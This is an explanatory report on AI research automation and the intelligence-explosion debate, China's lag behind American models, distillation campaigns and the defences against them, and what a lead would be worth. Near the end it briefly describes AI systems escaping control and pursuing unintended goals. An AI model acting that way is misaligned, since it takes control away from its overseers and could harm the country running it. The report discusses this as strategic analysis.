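A larger workforce does not guarantee faster progress, because each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. Economists measure the net effect with a number called r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles.

Suppose that AI does all the research and that the workforce grows in proportion to software efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency then doubles the workforce, but the next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one did. It therefore takes

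2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 87 months | 27 years |
| 1 | The same length | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.3 | 15% shorter | 1.4 months | 2.7 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times more efficient. At 0.7, the loop slows down, though it may start very fast. At 1, it keeps a steady pace. At 1.3, it accelerates, and the formula gives infinitely many doublings within the first 41 months, which is impossible.

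The formula optimistically assumes that AI can do all of the research without people, that shortages of compute and data never slow the work, and that doubling efficiency doubles the useful workforce. It also keeps r constant, although r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits.

The formula also ignores how long each round of the loop takes. Toby Ord calls this the generation time, and in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) he argues that earlier models neglected it. Training runs can take three months or more, so the 1.4-month doubling in the table would be possible only if developers could keep improving a model without retraining it. Ord also finds that growth towards infinity is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply, and that growth can be faster than exponential without heading towards infinity.

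### Is the loop strong enough?

Chan and colleagues' central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three fields of AI research. They come from earlier work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. The 90% intervals are wide, and two of the three include values below 1. Chan and colleagues then put the averages into the equation that Whitfill and colleagues used for research on algorithms,

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

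with E now standing for research labour rather than experimental compute. With λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, r is λ/β, or about 1.4, and each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times faster after about 17 months, which is where their estimate of a year and a half comes from.

These estimates could be too high or too low. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the authors who had published in each field. Compute also grew rapidly over the same period, so some of the progress they credited to researchers may have come from extra chips, which would make their estimate of r too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after pre-training, which would make them too low.

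Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked whether the loop is already strong enough to keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or compute. In their model, its strength is

r × research gain per ECI point × ECI points gained from better algorithms

and acceleration sustains itself when the result is greater than 1. They set r at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate that about 2.7 times more efficient algorithms add 6.5 ECI points. Each point must therefore make research at least 15% more productive (1/6.5).

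They estimate that the actual gain is about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI had made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point. By this estimate, the loop is a little over half as strong as it needs to be.

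Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gains, so the loop may be weaker than this. But they also think each point is probably worth more now than at the start, which an average over 16 points would hide. Two of them, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### How much research does AI already do?

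Most of the figures come from the laboratories themselves. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude completes with only high-level human supervision. According to Chan and colleagues, that share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. The company had not found a sustained doubling in its overall pace of progress by then, so the large increase in automation had not yet produced an equally clear increase in results.

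OpenAI announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Naam points out that OpenAI's models needed human help on research tasks much shorter than coding benchmarks had suggested they would.

Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so research output will have risen by less. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried several standard economic models and found that each implied that coding agents alone had made researchers more than twice as productive. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with the result.

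Staff surveys are even weaker evidence. METR reviewed a February risk report from Anthropic and objected to the staff survey's sample size, framing and lack of detail. It also noted that people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them.

Peer review offers a more independent check. Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that came up with research ideas, tested them and wrote a paper on the results. The paper passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, where standards can be lower than at the main conference. This suggests that AI can carry out a research project from start to finish, but one accepted paper is little evidence of how often it can do so or how much such research would improve AI.

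### Has the loop already sped up Anthropic?

METR's November report found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. This suggests a real acceleration, and it is more recent than Anthropic's own finding. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, although it considers this share very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Researchers mostly use the models as assistants, and fully autonomous work plays a smaller part.

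In informal polls, employees using Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express reports that this was twice their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. If the company's models are improving only twice as fast, much of the reported productivity gain either is not real or does not result in better models.

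METR is confident that training compute did not grow faster during this period, so training compute cannot explain the acceleration. Critics cited in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reply that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing faster than its models' capabilities. Both claims can be true, because Anthropic also buys compute for experiments and for running AI systems that do research. METR adds that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the acceleration look larger than it is.

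Anthropic has told investors that it may "imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks it already has. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it is hard to tell by how much. He defended the heavy redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying details of what drives the speedup could help other developers go faster.

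### Naam's two objections

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam accepts that AI is helping to improve AI but estimates that this feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. His first objection is that returns diminish at every step. For example, token use per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold, but experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. At that rate, doubling experiments would take roughly a thousand times as many tokens.

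The example may be better evidence about chips than about AI researchers, since OpenAI needs compute both to plan the experiments and to run them. A count of experiments also doesn't show whether they have become more useful.

The models that Naam criticises already include diminishing returns, which r measures, so the disagreement is about how quickly returns diminish. If the loop were 5 to 10 times too weak, Cunningham and colleagues' formula implies that all the progress from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.8 made research only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive. That is possible, since the reported fourfold gain is probably too high. But Kwa's calculation suggests that productivity at least doubled. If it doubled, the loop would be about three and a half times too weak.

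In a second essay, Naam argues that running many agents in parallel adds speed more than ability. A thousand copies of a model can work on a thousand separate problems, but when they all work on one hard problem, the gains shrink quickly and may stop. If each tenfold increase in agents brings only the same small gain, the loop of AI improving AI weakens. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous math problem, by running about 10,000 agents at once for 88 hours. Naam points out that we can't tell from the number of agents how much the additional ones contributed.

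This is a more serious challenge to the models. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Naam notes that in the paper's illustrative model, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of papers. Chan and colleagues' λ of 1.40 implies that doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, r would fall to 0.99 and the acceleration would disappear.

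A defender could reply that λ and β are both estimated from the history of human research, which mostly determines their ratio. If λ is really 1, β should be lower too. If r stays at about 1.4, progress would still become ten times faster, but after about two years instead of 17 months. Naam's objection is therefore strongest if copies of a model add less than extra people do. That is plausible, because the copies are likely to share the same ideas and blind spots.

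But experiments with many copies of one model leave out half of the loop, in which the model itself improves. Chan and colleagues note that a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. If so, more copies help less than modelers assume, but better AI helps more. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

Other writers are similarly divided. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* reports a finding by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas that each unit of AI progress has required more research spending than the last. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from failing at simple addition to solving a famous problem in about three years. AI research has many measurable goals, but testing an idea usually takes more compute than checking a proof.

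### Do experiments limit the loop?

Even free labour might not speed up research much without enough compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs used 10%.

The effect depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments. Let L be research labour, E experimental compute and R the research they produce together, with all three starting at 1. If R = √(L · E), a hundred times more labour produces ten times more research. But if

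R = 2 / (1/L + 1/E)

the same increase in labour less than doubles R, and even infinite labour cannot raise it above 2.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied how AI companies responded to changes in the relative prices of researchers and compute, to estimate how well labour can replace compute. Their results were inconclusive. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that better software alone cannot produce an intelligence explosion if the compute needed for experiments grows in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms would not solve this, because they improve experiments and training runs equally.

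If small experiments are enough, the loop could keep going on a fixed stock of chips. Researchers can already use small models to predict some properties of much larger ones, as the scaling laws show, and AI might make such predictions better. Small experiments can also mislead, since some methods work well only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula:

C = min(A, T) · T

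C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the developer gets more chips. However, the rapid growth of compute may have led researchers to methods that suit large scale. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that don't need more of it.

If AI automates only some parts of AI research, the result could also be a short burst of progress. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI can improve only one. Even if that process becomes free, training would still cost half as much as before. Nathan Lambert likewise argues in *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects, that the kind of research AI can automate is too narrow.

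Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* notes that synthetic data works best where answers are easy to check. Any acceleration from AI doing AI research could therefore be limited to certain subjects. AI might get much better at writing algorithms while its progress in other work levelled off.

METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months. METR has little confidence in this finding because its view changed several times during the investigation. Even if the finding is correct, it applies to a company whose compute is still growing, so it doesn't show what would happen if compute stopped growing.

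### Why a weak loop still matters

A loop that cannot sustain itself can still amplify progress from other sources. Suppose that its strength is f, where 1 is the level at which it becomes self-sustaining. An improvement that comes from more chips or staff leads to a further improvement f times as large, then another f² times as large, and so on. The total is

1 + f + f² + … = 1 / (1 − f)

Cunningham and colleagues' figures put f at about 0.56, which would eventually make progress 2.3 times as fast as without the loop. Naam's estimate puts f between 0.1 and 0.2, which would make progress only 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast. The doubling METR found at Anthropic would fit an f of about 0.5 if AI caused most of it and the loop has already had its full effect.

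At that strength, the loop would keep AI improving at its old pace even if slower investment halved the growth rate of compute and staff. But if compute and staff stopped growing altogether, the loop would have no growth left to amplify, and progress would gradually fade.

Full automation would raise f to r if the useful workforce grew in proportion to software efficiency. AI could then prevent a plateau without more chips only if r were at least 1 with compute fixed. Existing estimates of r come from years when compute was growing fast, so they cannot show whether r would be that high without that growth.

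## How far behind is China, and how do its laboratories keep up?

China's best AI models are about seven months behind the best American ones. Estimates range from a few weeks to nine months, mostly because they use different tests and dates. Chinese laboratories have far fewer chips than American ones but keep up partly through their own research and partly by learning from existing American work. Copying the outputs of American models may halve the lag, but there is little evidence for that figure.

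### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI measures China's lag by taking the ECI score of the best Chinese model on a given day and finding when the best American model last had about the same score. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months. It peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, and never fell below four months.

The seven-month gap is a backward-looking measure, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* It shows how long ago American models were at the level Chinese models have reached now. A forward-looking measure would estimate how long China needs to reach the current American level. That matters more to a government, but it requires forecasting each side's chips, talent and help from AI. If Chinese progress slowed, China could need much longer than seven months to match today's best American model.

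Most estimates from 2026 are close to Epoch's average or somewhat lower. The UK's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, NDTV reports. DeepSeek put its own V4 model three to six months behind, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, used METR's time horizons to estimate a lag of 4.4 months, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware. Mozilla compared open-weight models with closed ones, which gives similar results to comparing Chinese models with American ones because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight.

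### Why some people think the gap has closed

Stanford's 2026 AI Index concluded that the performance gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed". Business Today reports that Anthropic's best model led by 2.7% in March 2026, and that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025. On Epoch's index, by contrast, every leading model from 2023 through 2025 was American.

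The choice of test probably explains much of this disagreement. In its previous edition, the AI Index measured the gap with Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena's ratings for the best models are around 1,500, so a 2.7% difference would be about 40 points. Under the usual formula for such ratings,

chance of winning a vote = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference/400))

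the American model would win about 56% of the time. But votes are a poor test of advanced ability. Many people ask questions that both models answer well, and few voters can check a difficult proof or a long program. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, topped Arena's coding leaderboard. Yet a joint assessment by the American and British governments put it about six months behind American models in cyber capabilities, CFR reports.

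Harder tests can also make the gap look larger. At the start of September, the best open-weight model was three points behind the best closed one on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Artificial Analysis then changed its tests. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that by late November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. New American models and the new tests each account for part of that 18-point gap.

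Estimates of the gap also depend on when they are made. In July, just after Moonshot and Alibaba released new models, Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. (Alibaba owns the South China Morning Post, which published the article.) By late November, after several American releases, Tom's Hardware reported that the lag could grow to nine months.

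All of these estimates compare models that the public can use. ChinaTalk points out that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. It therefore adds about two months to the American lead, though this figure is one writer's judgement, not a measurement. The lag between public models is the relevant one for a company choosing software, but the best unreleased models matter more for AI research or military use.

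### Learning from a stronger model

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capabilities into those that come from China's own chips, talent and data, and those that come from the United States. They think distillation deserves particular attention because it may contribute a lot and American companies can do something about it.

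In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This takes much less compute than learning the same skills through RL, because the model can learn from every token of a worked solution rather than only from the final result. American companies now use more than half of their compute for RL and related methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A Chinese laboratory that distills the resulting models avoids part of that computation.

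DeepSeek used its own models to show how well distillation can work. It trained a small model on 800,000 examples generated by its most powerful one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. Laboratories everywhere distill their own models. American companies and officials object to "adversarial" distillation, in which a developer extracts abilities from a competitor's model without permission, often through false accounts.

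Imitation alone is unlikely to make a model better than the one it copies. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned the company's AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that a Chinese news outlet paraphrased him as saying that copying Claude could keep closing the gap but would make it hard to get ahead. He may also have wanted to avoid trouble with the White House.

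After training a model on copied solutions, developers can improve it further with their own RL. In a memorandum of 23 April 2026, the White House claimed that models built by unauthorised distillation do not match the full performance of the originals. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied the next day that this was no longer always true, citing the cybersecurity skills of the Chinese model GLM 5.1.

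Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that distillation helps a laboratory most with abilities for which it has no full training process of its own. Much distillation is more mundane, such as using a model to clean up existing data.

### The campaigns disclosed in 2026

Early in 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published evidence that Chinese companies were extracting abilities from their models on a large scale. According to Wildeford and Bearman's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, Anthropic named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax and counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax made about 13 million of those exchanges and concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model writes, runs and corrects programs by itself.

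Anthropic's second report, in September, described a much larger effort, in which five Chinese companies collected more than 180 million messages in five months. ChinaTalk attributes 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, which targeted software engineering and other long tasks, and adds that Xiaomi collected its customers' coding sessions. Interconnected had argued earlier that small laboratories needed distillation more than those inside large technology companies, which have plenty of data from their other businesses. The Alibaba campaign suggests large companies find it useful too.

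These figures come from a company that competes with the laboratories it accuses and wants Congress to outlaw industrial-scale distillation. Several Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress. The number of messages also doesn't measure how much a model improved, since 10,000 well-chosen solutions may teach it more than a million routine ones. But some independent evidence does suggest copying, since Chinese models measurably resemble American ones and sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT.

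### Can American laboratories stop it?

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use automatic classifiers to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic also charges for requests that Claude refuses, so distillers pay for failed attempts. It says early evidence shows that distillers now collect 90–99% less data. OpenAI says its own testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in fewer than 1%. These protections might cost Anthropic about 5–7% of its revenue, according to the Hindustan Times.

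Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around these measures. In China, grey-market "transfer stations" resell access to Claude through foreign computers, and some also sell their customers' prompts and Claude's answers as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Other models improved greatly when trained on these reconstructions.

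Coding ability is especially hard to protect from copying. When Claude works on a program, it has to send the developer's computer instructions about which files to edit and which tests to run, so its actions are visible even if its reasoning is hidden. A Chinese laboratory can copy those actions, run the tests to see which ones worked and train its own model on the successes. Coding is also the skill that contributes most directly to AI research.

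### Ideas, data, theft and chips

Chinese laboratories can also learn from American ones without using their models. Researchers publish papers and blog posts, change jobs and talk at parties, so rivals learn which ideas work without having to run the experiments that failed. Just knowing that something is possible saves effort. This may help explain MIRI's finding that the compute needed to repeat an existing achievement falls much faster than the usual estimates of algorithmic progress suggest.

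Training material gets cheaper in a similar way. Leading laboratories pay a premium for new datasets and RL environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises. A few months later, the suppliers often sell the same products more widely and for much less. ChinaTalk imagines two identical laboratories, one of which waits and buys at a tenth of the price. The laboratory that waits gets the same training results and can spend the savings elsewhere.

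Theft could provide a larger shortcut. A spy who copied a model's weights would obtain the whole model, while a laboratory with stolen research notes would still have to pay for training. In congressional testimony reported by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a witness accused China of stealing American trade secrets and hardware. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much theft reduces the lag.

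American chips are easier to trace. The White House claims that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned chips located in Thailand. Banyan Hill's *The Nvidia Scandal Could Help America Win the AI Race* reports that Reuters found more than $3.2 billion in Chinese computing projects whose documents specify restricted Nvidia chips. That sum covers entire facilities, some of which do not exist yet. Chinese companies have also rented chips in other Asian countries. The United States recently tightened its rules on such rentals, and Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, has reportedly delayed releases because it has fewer advanced chips.

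A laboratory that is short of chips can still gather enough to train one strong model, but it may then have too few to serve its customers. Moonshot reportedly had to stop accepting new subscribers after it released Kimi K3. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls affect a country's whole AI industry more than any single training run.

### How far behind would China be without distillation?

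The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has made the most detailed estimate. As ChinaTalk describes it, the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones, including what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how AI has improved with compute in the past, that advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. From limited evidence, such as DeepSeek's experiments with small models, the institute estimates that distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months, leaving 6.5, which is close to the measured lag.

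A rough calculation supports the first step. Suppose that both sides have equally good algorithms and that their effective compute grows at the same rate. The lead in years is then

lead = log(compute ratio) / log(yearly growth of effective compute)

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about 11-fold a year. At that rate, a 16-fold compute advantage equals 1.16 years of growth (log 16 / log 11), or about 14 months. The institute's figure of 13 months implies 3.25 months for each doubling of the advantage, since 16 is four doublings.

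The result therefore depends a lot on the compute ratio, and estimates of that ratio differ. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put US compute at about five times China's and expected a lag of three to six months. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the United States received about 72% of the world's new AI computing power between 2022 and June 2026 and China less than 10%, a ratio of at least seven. Countries divide their chips among many companies and uses, so a national ratio can differ from the ratio between leading laboratories. The table applies the institute's 3.25 months per doubling to each ratio and assumes that distillation always recovers half the lead.

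| American compute advantage | Lead without distillation | Lead with distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 5× | 7.5 months | 3.8 months |
| 7× | 9.1 months | 4.6 months |
| 16× | 13 months | 6.5 months |

All three results in the last column fall within the range of published estimates, so the measured lag can't show which compute ratio is right.

The estimate of 6.5 months for distillation is weaker still. In DeepSeek's experiments, the company had full access to its own teacher model, including its reasoning. A competitor that sees only part of the reasoning may gain less, and gains in a small model may not carry over to a large one. ChinaTalk suspects that fast-following is worth more than 6.5 months, because the institute's estimate leaves out second-hand data, borrowed ideas and theft. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft puts the current lag at three to six months and estimates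 that it could almost double without distillation. The institute estimates a similar proportional increase, but from a longer lag.

Another explanation is that Chinese laboratories use their chips more efficiently. Chip shortages give them a strong reason to save compute, and DeepSeek has developed influential methods for this, including a more efficient form of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. To recover 6.5 months this way alone, Chinese laboratories would have to offset half of a 16-fold advantage, measured in doublings. Sixteen-fold is four doublings, so they would need two, which means getting four times as much from each unit of compute.

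A lasting fourfold advantage in efficiency seems unlikely. Epoch AI points out that better methods help a laboratory with little compute catch up only if they help it much more than they help its rivals. Chinese laboratories publish many of their methods and release their models' weights, so American companies can adopt the same improvements. The Americans can also run more experiments to find new ones. Chinese laboratories could still have an unpublished advantage, and even a smaller one, combined with some distillation, would explain the lag just as well as the institute's account does.

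The new defences against distillation could help test these explanations. If they keep working and Chinese progress depends heavily on distillation, the lag should grow. It can grow by at most one month per month, even if Chinese progress stops completely, so an increase of 6.5 months starting in October 2026 would take until at least April 2027. The United States also tightened its rules on rented chips at about the same time, so it will be hard to tell which measure caused any increase.

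### From a lag to a capability gap

A lag says how many months separate two countries, but not how much better the leader's model is. If the leader has improved at a steady rate, the capability gap is

gap = leader's yearly growth × lag in years

At 15 ECI points a year, a seven-month lag equals about 9 points (15 × 7/12), slightly more than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Adding two months for unreleased models raises the gap to about 11 points. Without distillation, the estimated lead would be 13 months, or about 16 points.

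Epoch's scores from late 2025 fit the formula well. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145.3, a difference of 8.7 points. But that difference is very uncertain, because Epoch's interval for Qwen3-Max alone runs from about 140 to 153.

The formula is less accurate for open-weight models in 2026. Epoch AI found that they trailed closed models by four months on average, which should mean a gap of about 5 points, but the measured gap was 8. One reason is that progress comes in steps. If a follower matches the leader and the leader releases a model 8 points better the next day, the gap is 8 points but the lag is only one day. The leader may also have been improving faster than 15 points a year.

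A single number for general ability also hides differences between fields. A follower may be close in coding, where it can copy a lot and check the results, and further behind in work that is harder to test. The formula doesn't include how many copies of a model each country can run. If China matched the best American model, the capability gap would be zero, but a laboratory with 16 times as much compute could still run about 16 times as many copies.

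## What would a lead be worth if progress accelerated?

If AI progress accelerated, a seven-month American lead would be worth much more than it is now, because each month would contain more progress. It probably still would not let the United States dominate China. To do that, the United States would have to improve its AI faster than China could copy it, and use that advantage to gain power over a nuclear-armed country before that country reacted. If China believed this was about to happen, it would have a reason to attack first.

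### The argument for a decisive lead

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to Mateusz, who analysed the idea for the research group Convergence Analysis, Bostrom meant enough technological and other advantages to achieve "complete world domination". Two essays from 2024 did most to popularise the idea as a reason for the United States to race China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote of a "decisive economic and military advantage", and Dario Amodei wrote of "robust military superiority". Mateusz treats both phrases as equivalent to Bostrom's term, but a country could have robust military superiority without being able to dominate the world.

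The argument needs four premises. AI must speed up its own improvement, and the leader must gain more from this than the follower. The follower must be unable to copy the results in time, and the leader must turn its better AI into power before its rivals react. Even if each premise had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, there would be only a 24% chance that all four are true.

The first premise is already partly true, since AI seems to have sped up research at Anthropic, though nobody knows whether the effect could sustain itself. Even if it could, the other three premises would still need to hold.

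### How acceleration changes the gap

At today's growth of 15 ECI points a year, a seven-month lag is a capability gap of about 9 points. If growth tripled to 45 points a year and the lag stayed the same, the gap would be about 26 points (45 × 7/12), roughly the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. At the 29 points a year that METR estimated for Anthropic's recent models, the gap would be about 17 points.

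The gap would widen gradually, because it depends on how much the leader has improved over the past seven months. It would be about 14 points two months after growth tripled and would take seven months to reach 26 points.

An unchanged lag also means that Chinese progress triples seven months after American progress does. Other timings give very different results, as the table shows. It starts from today's gap of about 9 points and gives where the two countries would stand a year after the first acceleration.

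| Whose progress triples | Capability gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country's | 9 points | 7 months |
| Both countries' at once | 9 points | 2 months |
| America's, then China's seven months later | 26 points | 7 months |
| Only America's | 39 points | 10 months |

If both countries accelerate, the capability gap stays the same but the lag in months shrinks, because China covers the same distance in a third of the time. If only the United States accelerates, the lag grows by just three months in the first year. That figure understates the American lead, because China, at its old pace, would need more than two and a half years to reach the level of the best American model at the end of that year.

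The second premise therefore requires the leader's research to accelerate earlier or more than the follower's.

### Secrecy and theft

American laboratories could lengthen the lag by keeping their best models secret. They already hold some models back for a couple of months. In two months, the best models improve by 2.5 ECI points at today's pace, and would improve by 7.5 at three times that pace. Holding a model back also prevents Chinese laboratories from distilling it. A laboratory would have good reason to keep its best model in-house for longer if the model were more valuable for doing research than as a product.

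Theft could shorten the lag much more abruptly, since China's lag would fall to zero the day it stole the weights of the best American model. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable to protect their model weights from a determined state without government help.

If American progress continued at 45 points a year and China could not improve the stolen model, the gap would return to 15 points within four months. China could use the model to do its own research, but with fewer chips it could run fewer copies. A single theft is therefore worth less when progress is fast, unless it also reveals how to make the next model. Repeated thefts could keep the gap small.

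### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

*2028*, a policy paper Anthropic published in May 2026, argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. If AI progressed at three times today's pace, a 12-month lead would be worth about 45 ECI points, nearly as much as the improvement from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5.2.

Anthropic describes two scenarios. In the first, the United States has stopped chip smuggling, closed Chinese companies' access to restricted chips in foreign data centres and curbed distillation. China then has to wait until 2029 or 2030 for the abilities that American models gain in 2028. In the second, the United States has done none of this, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China adopts AI faster than the United States does, sells cheap AI to poorer countries and gains the advantage even though its models are slightly worse.

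The case for a lasting lead depends on compute. Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. It cites another estimate that Huawei's chips will supply 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic expects this advantage to give American laboratories better algorithms too, especially as AI does more of the research.

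The compute advantage alone would not produce such a long lead. The Institute for Progress's estimate implies that effective compute doubles every 3.25 months. At that rate, an 11-fold advantage is worth about 11 months without distillation, and a 24-month lead would require an advantage of about 170-fold. Faster progress makes a long lead even harder to achieve, because a fixed compute advantage is then worth fewer months. If effective compute doubled three times as often, an 11-fold advantage would be worth less than four months.

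Anthropic's estimate therefore requires American algorithms to also pull ahead. That could happen if AI researchers run on American chips and their discoveries stay secret. But Anthropic also says that Chinese laboratories use American models to speed up their own AI research, which would accelerate progress in both countries.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument. It asks the government to tighten chip controls, act against distillation and promote exports of American AI, all of which would help it compete with cheaper Chinese rivals. Its arguments could still be right, and the Institute for Progress's disputed estimate of a 13-month lead without distillation falls within the range Anthropic gives.

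### Can China follow closely enough?

Sceptics doubt that either country could keep such a lead. In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen quotes the writer Dan Wang, who thinks that if an American laboratory achieved superintelligence, Chinese ones would probably follow closely. Wang argues that unless the advantage were immediately decisive, the United States might lose its monopoly, as it did with the atomic bomb.

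Drexel (2026), a fellow at the Hudson Institute, makes a similar argument in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*. Drexel notes that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years and that Chinese laboratories trail American ones by months. Drexel also doubts that superior technology would automatically spread American values. American engineers designed the early internet to resist central control, but China turned it into a tool of surveillance and censorship.

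The comparison with the bomb is less reassuring if AI progress accelerates. Soviet scientists had four years to copy a weapon that changed fairly slowly. Under a tenfold acceleration, a seven-month lag would cover more AI progress than four years do now. Drexel partly avoids this problem by doubting that a takeoff will happen, but he wrote in June 2026, before METR reported the acceleration at Anthropic. His argument is strong if progress continues steadily, but acceleration would make it much weaker.

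Roggeveen adds that being first mattered a lot in the Second World War, when the countries were already fighting for survival. He thinks it is less clear how much being second, third or fourth mattered during the Cold War. The same seven-month lead could therefore be worth far more during a war over Taiwan than in peacetime.

### Turning better AI into power

A lead in ECI points does not by itself let a government threaten anyone. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that AGI would not automatically make the country that built it dominant. The country would have to apply AGI to particular tasks, and AGI would have to do them better or more cheaply than the alternatives. This might sometimes be unworkable.

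Stokes proposes five mechanisms by which AGI could change the balance of power:

- **Economic growth:** AGI could raise output and productive capacity.
- **Information:** it could give a country more influence over what people around the world read and believe.
- **Military power:** it could provide new weapons and other military capabilities.
- **Loss of control:** AI systems could pursue goals that nobody intended, on a large scale.
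- **Politics:** the changes that AGI brings could strengthen or weaken a country from within.

Some of these could hurt the leader. An AI system that escaped control might do the most damage in the country that ran it, and mass unemployment could weaken even a government that led on every technical measure.

The mechanisms also work at different speeds, and software changes fastest. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers used its Mythos Preview model to fix more security bugs in one month than they had in all of 2025. Anthropic also thinks armies could deploy new AI abilities within weeks. That seems plausible for cyberattacks and for finding targets in existing data, but new ships and factories would take longer because they have to be built.

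Stokes divides the competition into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one comes close to it, only that country has it, and finally both have it. He warns that the phases could blur together because AGI might arrive gradually or in secret.

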